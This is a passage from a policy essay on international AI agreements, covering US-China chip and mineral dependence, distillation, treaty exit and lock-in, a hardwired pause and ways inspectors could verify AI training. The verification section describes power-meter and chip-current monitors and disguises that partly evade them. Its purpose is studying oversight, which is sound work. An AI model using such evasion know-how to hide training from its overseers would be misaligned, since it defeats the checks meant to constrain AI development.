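China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But about a week later, on 24 November, it extended the pause on its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. It had already extended the suspension of its newer rare-earth controls to 10 January, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Each government still seems to fear what the other could withhold. However, a truce extended two months at a time gives neither much reason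 to count on future supply, and such uncertainty is dangerous under Copeland's theory.

China and the United States have both kept working to replace imports from each other during the truce. Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere*, a Romanian report, says that Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next large model on Huawei chips. Chinese companies need more Huawei chips than Nvidia chips to get the same computing power, but cheap electricity and state subsidies make this affordable. The United States is doing something similar with minerals. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

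China's government set up a large fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the 2022 American controls, so some of the shift to domestic chips would have happened anyway. The controls probably made it more urgent by giving Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

Replacing a hub can also take a long time. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in mines elsewhere and stockpiled the metals. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Such dependence could outlast the first years of an AI agreement.

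Smuggling makes it hard to judge how much the controls have achieved. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025 despite the restrictions, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The controls may have denied China many chips if the low figure is right, but much of their effect may have been to raise the price if the true number is near the high end.

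US chip export controls on China would be a poor test of whether dependence restrains defection even if they blocked every chip. The United States did not offer China full access in return for safer or slower AI development, so China could not gain access by showing restraint. The controls can instead show whether withholding chips slows a rival, and how hard the rival then works to replace them.

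### The suspension of June 2026

Dependence on American models is even easier to use as a weapon, because the seller keeps the models on its own computers. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic had to disable both.

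TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the shutdown as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. That is alarming for a government whose hospitals, banks or ministries use them. The ban excluded users for being foreign rather than for any breach of an AI rule, which makes it more alarming. A threat can change people's behaviour only if good behaviour protects them from it, and customers in allied countries could have done nothing to keep their access.

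Dependent states can spread their purchases among several suppliers or develop their own capacity. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, recommended in July that development aid treat computing power as basic infrastructure for poorer countries. But most states cannot build frontier models. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. For many countries, the practical alternative to an American model is a Chinese one that anyone can download and that cannot be switched off remotely.

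Some customers were already moving away from American models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, the American share of use fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The suspension may have contributed, but price is a likelier cause. A cheap DeepSeek model costs 14 cents per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. OpenRouter's customers are also unlikely to be representative of governments.

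### Drafting as a second dependence

Chinese developers depend on American progress as well as American chips. A follower can train its model on the answers of a leader's model, which researchers call distillation. It can also copy methods the leader has shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training material for much less. These are all forms of drafting, a term borrowed from cycling.

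Distillation happens on a large scale. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax accounting for roughly 13 million. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba, which came to light in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

ChinaTalk estimates the value of drafting by comparing the observed gap of six to seven months with the gap it would expect without drafting. It bases the second figure on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times the computing power of the leading Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers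 about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth slightly more, so it puts the gap without drafting at 13 to 14 months.

The two halves of the estimate are consistent, since 13 minus 6.5 is close to the observed gap. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and anything else that helps Chinese developers, possibly including more efficient use of their chips, could account for part of the same difference. ChinaTalk doubts that they use chips more efficiently, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

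The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 16. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The Korea Times' national shares imply only a fivefold advantage, which at the same rate would give a lead of about 7.5 months and leave almost nothing for drafting to explain. The larger ratio is probably better because it compares the companies that build frontier models, while the national figures also count computing power used for other purposes.

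Another problem is that ChinaTalk would add two months to the gap to account for unreleased American models. If the true gap is about nine months and drafting saves China at least 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, put the gap at only two to three months, well below most other estimates.

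**If the leader slows alone,** drafting makes the cost smaller than it first appears. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own developers without losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement with China first. One reason is that progress requires ever larger multiples of compute, so giving up even half of it costs only one doubling. IFP's figures can be extended to show roughly where the lead would settle:

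| Compute that American developers give up | American advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | about 10 months | about 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | about 3 months |

The United States would keep a lead in every row, but not necessarily one that its government would accept. The table also assumes that China's computing power stays the same. If Huawei's new chips doubled it, the lead would shrink by as much as if American developers had given up half of their own computing power.

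By contrast, if American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or widen.

Drafting helps a follower catch up, but a follower that takes the lead has nothing left to copy. If American developers stopped altogether, Chinese developers could still learn from the models already released, and after catching up they could continue at their own slower pace. Drafting therefore makes a partial slowdown safer for the leader than a long halt.

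Access to a model is also a poor basis for a threat. A government can refuse to export a machine, but every answer a developer sells can help the buyer train a rival model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers offer access through other countries, and the steps a model takes while writing software remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where Chinese developers seem to have gained most from drafting.

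### Market access as a lever

A regime can also use access to its members' markets to influence outsiders. Proposals for AI most often cite the model of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and no treaty followed. FATF checks whether each country has adequate laws and regulators, and puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks do most of the enforcing. They risk huge fines and the loss of their dollar business if they mishandle a suspicious customer, so many avoid listed countries altogether.

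Shlomit Wagman, who helped design and evaluate these standards, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the system changed behaviour "at scale". Independent research supports part of this claim. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced foreign capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than others.

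Laws are easier to change than conduct. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed about 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries, posing as clients who wanted to set up anonymous companies. Many firms never asked for proper identification, and those in tax havens asked more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. FATF's evaluators found in 2016 that the United States failed its standard on identifying company owners, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Small countries that need foreign banks have much more to fear from the lists than great powers do.

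Aviation has a similar system with a clearer penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends ICAO as a model for AI because its rules have adapted as aviation moved from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The strongest pressure comes from countries with large markets. If the American regulator decides that another country supervises its airlines poorly, those airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The regulator downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating 15 months later, after the Indian government had hired more inspectors.

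This system relies on each country to supervise its own companies honestly. Foreign regulators largely accepted American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX until two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regime would have the same problem if other countries had to trust Washington to supervise OpenAI or Beijing to supervise DeepSeek.

### Trager's proposal

In *Foreign Affairs* in December, Robert Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FATF and ICAO. It would certify countries whose laws met its safety standards, and its members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The standards might require outside evaluators to test models and might allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision. The body would learn about compliance from cloud providers and through information-sharing agreements with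 leading developers, without sending international inspectors into companies.

The penalties would use the supply chain described above. Members could refuse to import AI products that passed through badly regulated countries, and refuse to export chips, cloud services and the best models to them. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested combining import and export restrictions in this way. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* summarises their plan for an International AI Organization.

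Trager thinks that governments could set up the new body within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. Speed is the proposal's clearest advantage over a treaty. It would also be easy to check whether a country has adopted the standards, since anyone can read its laws, but it is much harder to check whether its companies obey them.

The penalties seem weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China already cannot buy the best lithography machines or chips, so threatening to withhold them adds little. A promise to restore access would be a much stronger incentive, but Washington would have to give up part of its advantage. The United States would be even harder to punish, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have to withhold exports from the country that protects them, and ASML's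 machines contain American parts.

Import restrictions have limits too. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, so there is often no sale to block. As a partial remedy, Tech Policy Press suggests letting websites and cloud companies host a foreign open model only after it passes American safety tests. Demis Hassabis's plan for an American standards body would eventually make similar tests a condition of entering the US market. TechCentral objects that he doesn't explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

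Market access also affects what companies sell more than what they build. A developer would not lose market access by using an uncertified model internally unless the certificate also covered development.

Economic dependence may best restrain American companies, which need foreign customers to pay for their data centres. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Losing a combined market of that size would be expensive. But these countries also depend on American models, and since June they have known how quickly they could lose access.

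## Lock-in and exit

A threat to cut off supplies weakens as a country learns to replace them. Other features of a regime create lock-in, meaning that leaving or breaking it becomes more damaging to a member over time. A government that would refuse to sign the same treaty today may stay in it because leaving would now harm the country too much.

### What makes a regime hard to leave

Members usually pass laws to carry out a treaty, and those laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them. A legislature can also restrict withdrawal from the treaty. In December 2023 the US Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, sets out three steps towards restraint and puts legislation last, because law would make the earlier voluntary arrangements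 durable.

A regime also creates officials and companies with a stake in it, such as the arms control experts in China's foreign ministry and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. DuPont opposed limits on these chemicals for years, but once it had invested in substitutes, it stood to lose if countries went back to CFCs.

In AI, most of the money depends on racing rather than restraint. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, and argues that investors have bet this capital on speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that when industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, shares fell in a day by 3% at Nvidia, 6% at Intel and 11% at SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder. One analyst it quoted expected little lasting harm to AI companies,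 which could keep selling their existing models. Still, few companies would profit from restraint when a new regime began, and many more would profit if it collapsed.

Shared infrastructure can keep even hostile governments in a joint project. On the International Space Station, American solar panels supply most of the power and Russian engines keep the station in orbit. Russia said in July 2022, five months after it invaded Ukraine, that it would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. This mutual dependence kept the project going but did not restrain the war. Finke mentions proposals for a similar arrangement for AI, in which members would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could stop a violator by withholding them. He does not count on such a system, which would require each government to let a rival switch off its data centres.

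Leaving can also end valuable benefits. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and took more than three years to do so. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the British government's independent forecaster, expects the departure to reduce productivity by about 4% in the long run. Few regimes have had more lock-in than the EU, and that lock-in slowed Britain's exit but did not prevent it.

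### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Lock-in matters most if the balance of power is changing. A rising state may sincerely want to promise not to exploit its strength later, and a declining state may want to believe it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore start a war that neither wants. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that researchers had focused too much on hidden information as a cause of war and too little on promises that states cannot make credible.

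In a simplified example with invented numbers, two countries dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 each year, and both value next year's benefit at 90% of this year's. The whole stream of benefits is worth 10, or 8 if a war destroys a fifth of it. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 40%, and the rising country will then offer it only the value of fighting at those odds, 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.

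Even if the rising country hands over everything this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 3.88 to the declining country, so it fights. If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 65%, peace would be worth 5.68 and the two could reach a bargain. The rising country can compensate the declining one for a slow shift in power, but may not be able to do so for a fast one.

A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem even if neither side is growing faster. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell showed that a state that waits while its rival can strike faces the equivalent of a large, rapid shift in power. A decisive AI breakout would have this effect. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that such theories explain why wars start but not how fighting could solve the problem, short of destroying one side.

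An AI agreement could fail in this way without a war, because the side that expects to weaken might refuse to sign or break out while it still can. The end of a pause is especially difficult. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan examines, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Whichever country has more chips in 2040 will have an advantage and be tempted to use it, whatever it promised in 2029. Lock-in can reduce this problem by making the old terms hard to abandon, much as the victorious states Ikenberry describes used institutions to bind themselves.

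### How often states leave

Most treaties let members leave. *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005) quotes the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who noted that a state using an exit clause does not need the other members' consent and often only has to give notice.

Exit clauses may strengthen a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the argument that a state joins more readily if it can leave when others leave or circumstances change. A long notice period also protects a member state from another's sudden departure, a point the paper takes from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

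A withdrawal delay can keep a state formally in a treaty without keeping it compliant. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and his government immediately stopped carrying out its pledge. But the agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States formally remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. His successor rejoined within months. Some treaties also bind states after they leave. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a member's departure.

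Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas compiled the most complete record of exits from international organisations. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), they counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their aims had diverged from those of other members and when others had already left. Nationalism, the usual explanation after Brexit, did not account for the pattern. In a 2025 book, they argue that governments often use exit to bargain for changes in an organisation, and that leaving damages their reputation.

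A state has little reason to leave an organisation that requires little of it, so the low number of withdrawals does not prove that lock-in works. The rate of withdrawal could also change. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, although many were offices or small groups that would not count as organisations in the 2019 data.

Leaving is also less serious if a state can come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and 2018, returned both times, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. But a country that left an AI agreement for two years might return with a lead that nobody could reverse.

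### How two nuclear treaties ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". President Bush gave notice in December 2001. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. Thirty-two members of Congress sued because he had not asked for congressional approval, but a judge dismissed the case.

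The ABM Treaty restrained the United States until the US withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Within days, the Pentagon broke ground in Alaska on silos for interceptor missiles that the treaty would have prohibited. The immediate consequences for the United States were small. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but no threat to Russia's security, and before the treaty ended, he signed a new one with Bush to reduce deployed warheads. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

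The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 may have done more harm later. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that could get past missile defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal. Work on at least one of them began in Soviet times, so the withdrawal was probably not the only cause. In any case, a government deciding whether to leave a treaty would give little weight to a reaction 16 years away.

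New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty, and stopped sharing data, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty's checks had therefore stopped three years before it expired in February 2026. With no new agreement to replace them, the limits then lapsed without either side withdrawing.

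For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. Trump has called for a new, "modernized" treaty, and he has long wanted one that also covers China. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has said that Russia will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. His statement is not binding, and the United States has to check Russia's compliance without inspectors.

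### The frozen ranking

A pause can also lock in the existing order of leader and follower, because it stops everyone where they are. That should make the leader more willing to sign and the follower less willing.

China, the follower, has reacted as this argument predicts. After Amodei called for slower development in September, the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper close to the government, described his plan as a Cold War tactic to hold back China and preserve American supremacy, according to *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, a Hebrew report by the Israeli site ynet. A leader that expects to pull further ahead also has a reason to refuse a freeze. Washington did not want a slowdown, and Trump said that the United States had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China.

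Gan's two-country game can show how unequal a pause a follower would accept. Suppose a pause freezes the follower's share of strategic control at *s* instead of dividing control equally. With the other numbers unchanged, the follower gets 0.9 × (1 + 4*s*) − 0.2 from pausing. The table gives the smallest share at which it would rather pause than race, which depends on how it expects the race to end and how dangerous it thinks racing is.

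| Result the follower expects from a race | With the dangers in Gan's example | With no danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal control | 8% | 35% |
| Complete control for the follower | 42% | 85% |

A follower that takes the danger seriously and expects a tie should accept almost any share, while one that sees no danger and expects to win would demand nearly everything. Chinese leaders' beliefs about risk may therefore matter more to an agreement than the exact size of the American lead.

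Freezing the ranking also changes which country is tempted to cheat. If the follower's share is 30%, it gets about 1.8 from the pause and 3.2 from a successful breakout. That gain of 1.4 is twice what each country would gain in Gan's equal version, while the leader, with 70%, would gain nothing from breaking out. Inspectors would therefore have most reason to watch the follower, which already considers the deal unfair.

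**An equal ceiling** would avoid part of this resentment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that China has no good reason to accept weaker AI than America's, so any pause is likely to set the same limit for both. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a freeze at each company's current level from a rule that lets laggards catch up to the leader but go no further. Under the second rule, the leader would lose its lead. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because following the leader speeds it up less as the gap closes. On that estimate, Washington would have to accept parity within about a year.

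The NPT is the best-known treaty that fixes a ranking among its members, since it permits only five of them to have nuclear weapons. In return for the other members not acquiring nuclear weapons, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India called the arrangement discriminatory and never joined. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage over the five, but in 1995 they agreed to make it permanent.

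Critics doubt that the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article, notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons and credits American protection with holding back most of the others. Three of those four never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature, so the count is weak evidence against the treaty's effect on members. The protection argument is stronger because it fits both Japan and West Germany, but the United States offers China no such protection.

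The NPT recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, and an AI treaty modelled on it could again place China in the privileged group with the United States. The countries asked to give something up would then be those with AI ambitions but no frontier developer, such as India. Some of them might refuse to sign, as India refused to sign the NPT in 1968.

### Finke's exit terms

Finke designs a way to end an agreement like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed and that no signatory can physically stop another's AI development.

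The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

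Finke would impose limits on AI at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them, because nobody yet knows how to specify when AI is safe enough. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer gave governments time to study the problem before they agreed on limits, but AI moves much faster. The organisation could not impose its conditions alone, because governments differ in how much they fear AI and would reject terms they found too loose or too strict.

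The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state that has not signed obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even without the clause, the law of treaties might let a member leave after a fundamental change of circumstances.

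Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It also suits an outsider better than a departing member such as the United States or China, which already has large data centres and could spend the notice period preparing a training run. At the end of 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington naval treaty, and its designers spent that time working on the battleship *Yamato*. But a battleship took years to build, and the United States laid down its first new one a week before Japan laid down the *Yamato*.

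The fixed term carries the same risk. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing for that. One unwilling great power could also end it by refusing an extension, much as New START ended. Keeping the cap in place until members agreed to lift it would give more protection, though governments might be less willing to sign.

### The hardwired pause

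A pause could instead rely on hardware that makes racing physically difficult. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run existing models to answer users' questions but lack operations needed for efficient training. They could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

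Governments would register the training chips already in use, check that nobody was training with them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen add in Mint that a few "scientific preserves" under international control could retain training chips for declared research.

The lock-in would grow each year as new chips replaced old ones. A government that left early in the pause could return its old chips to training within days, while one that left near the end would first have to manufacture a new stock of training chips. Makers of the new chips would also have a reason to support the pause, and customers would lose little of what AI already does for them.

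A narrow version of such a chip exists. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds one model permanently into its HC1 chip. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and far from the frontier. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, reports Taalas's claim that the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody has published an independent test. *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas can adapt the design to a different model in about two months by changing two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers.

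That flexibility would help owners move to newly approved models, but the factories that make inference-only chips could also go back to making training chips if their government allowed it. The pause would therefore depend on monitoring the factories, as the *Mint* article acknowledges.

Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as other work. He also thinks expensive chips leave a long trail of sales and tax records. Smuggled chips leave a poorer trail. Epoch AI's low estimate is that 290,000 Nvidia chips had reached China despite export controls, nearly three times the number in Fithian's example. These chips are probably too scattered to use together easily, but a census that missed them could make a secret training run possible,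 and more efficient training methods would reduce the number needed.

Inference-only chips would not stop all progress either. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with modest compute can reach frontier performance if it spends more compute on each answer, for example by making many attempts or working through a problem at length. Inference-only chips are built for this kind of work, so people would keep finding better ways to use existing models even while the pause prevented new generations.

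A pause would also freeze the current ranking. The *Mint* article warns that companies whose models were approved at the start could become privileged monopolists for a decade. Many of those companies would be American, while China would have to stop making training chips just as its industry was becoming able to supply them. The researchers assume that both governments already want a pause and need only proof that the other is keeping it. Holliday told *Nautilus* that political willingness may be the hardest part, though he thinks a crippling AI cyberattack could change it quickly.

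## What inspectors can check in AI development

A pause built into hardware would still need inspectors to watch chip factories and count the chips already in use. Most other limits on AI would need more, because inspectors would also have to learn what companies do with their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe in detail how they might do this. Their working paper, mainly from researchers at the think tank RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts and breaks the task into four questions:

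- Did a developer really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the data centres that inspectors know about do anything else?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or a large hidden collection of chips?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to find, so an inspection system is only about as good as its ability to detect that violation. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each of three kinds of violation and a 20% chance of catching a fourth, their chance of catching a cheating government would be close to 20%.

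Inspectors could look for evidence in six places, including a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

| What inspectors check | Main evidence | Who holds it | How intrusive | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Factory output, sales records, spot checks | Chipmakers, cloud companies, other owners | Low | Good for new chips, poor for chips already sold |
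| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, site visits | Governments, power companies, operators | Low to moderate | Good for large known sites |
| Training runs | Saved copies of the model, code, data, power readings | Developers | High without special protection | Experimental |
| Model weights | Results of tests on the model | Developers | High without special protection | Small pilots |
| Algorithmic research | Code, experiment records, staff testimony | Developers, individual researchers | Very high | Interviews possible now, automated review unproven |
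| Use inside companies | Records of what staff and AI systems ask models to do | Developers, cloud companies | Very high | Companies monitor themselves, outsiders cannot yet confirm it |

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty that would need almost all of these checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt progress towards AI far more intelligent than people, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. The researchers propose such broad restrictions because they think this AI could otherwise cause human extinction.

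Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times as much compute as the upper limit would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore supports the ban on large runs much better than it supports the approval rule for medium-sized ones.

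Governments would first have to find and register existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory onwards. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant features inside the chips might distinguish training from running existing models, which would allow fewer inspections. Each member would also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify.

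The paper doesn't expect governments to adopt all of this at once, so it proposes stages that build up to the full agreement. It says the controls would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warns that advances in AI could weaken them. It also concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information.

### Chips and data centres

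Production is the easiest stage to watch, since few factories can make advanced chips. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, checking that each is where its owner says it is. These checks would reveal little about anyone's models. Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China has a wide range, which suggests this difficulty.

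Large data centres are visible from above, use a lot of power and contain specialised equipment whose suppliers keep records. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. But finding a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

One way to find out is to compare the computing time available with the time that the declared work needed:

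chip-hours explained = declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The operator declares that the chips did 8 × 10²⁴ operations to answer customers' questions. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, that work would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At the same rate, the other 1.6 million chip-hours could have done about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run.

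At 31% utilisation, however, the declared work explains everything. An honest company with inefficient software could therefore appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the equipment, so inspectors would need to understand both very well.

Electricity use offers a separate check. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and lighter communication, so their power use has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre with a power meter outside the operator's control. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight kinds of disguise, only an extreme version of one defeated it, though the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs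 over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the compute needed by 93% to 267%. These results still need confirmation in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related idea on real hardware, though only on one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model. The method recorded the electric current the chip drew during permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

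At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on good recordings of permitted work, because faulty ones can make it miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

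### Confirming a training run without seeing the model

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with certain code and data. Inspectors could repeat the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original and give them a copy of the model. Baker and colleagues build on earlier academic proposals for a cheaper check, in which inspectors repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that neither side can misuse. With details from later work, it would go roughly as follows:

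1. The developer starts from random initial weights and feeds in the training data in a random order, using a method that lets inspectors confirm that both were random. This makes it harder to invent a record afterwards.
2. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters them.
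3. The two sides set up a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so the developer cannot rig them. The developer controls the room around them and limits what information leaves, so the inspectors cannot take the model.
4. The inspectors choose pairs of consecutive copies at random. The developer loads these into the cluster along with the code and data that it used between them.
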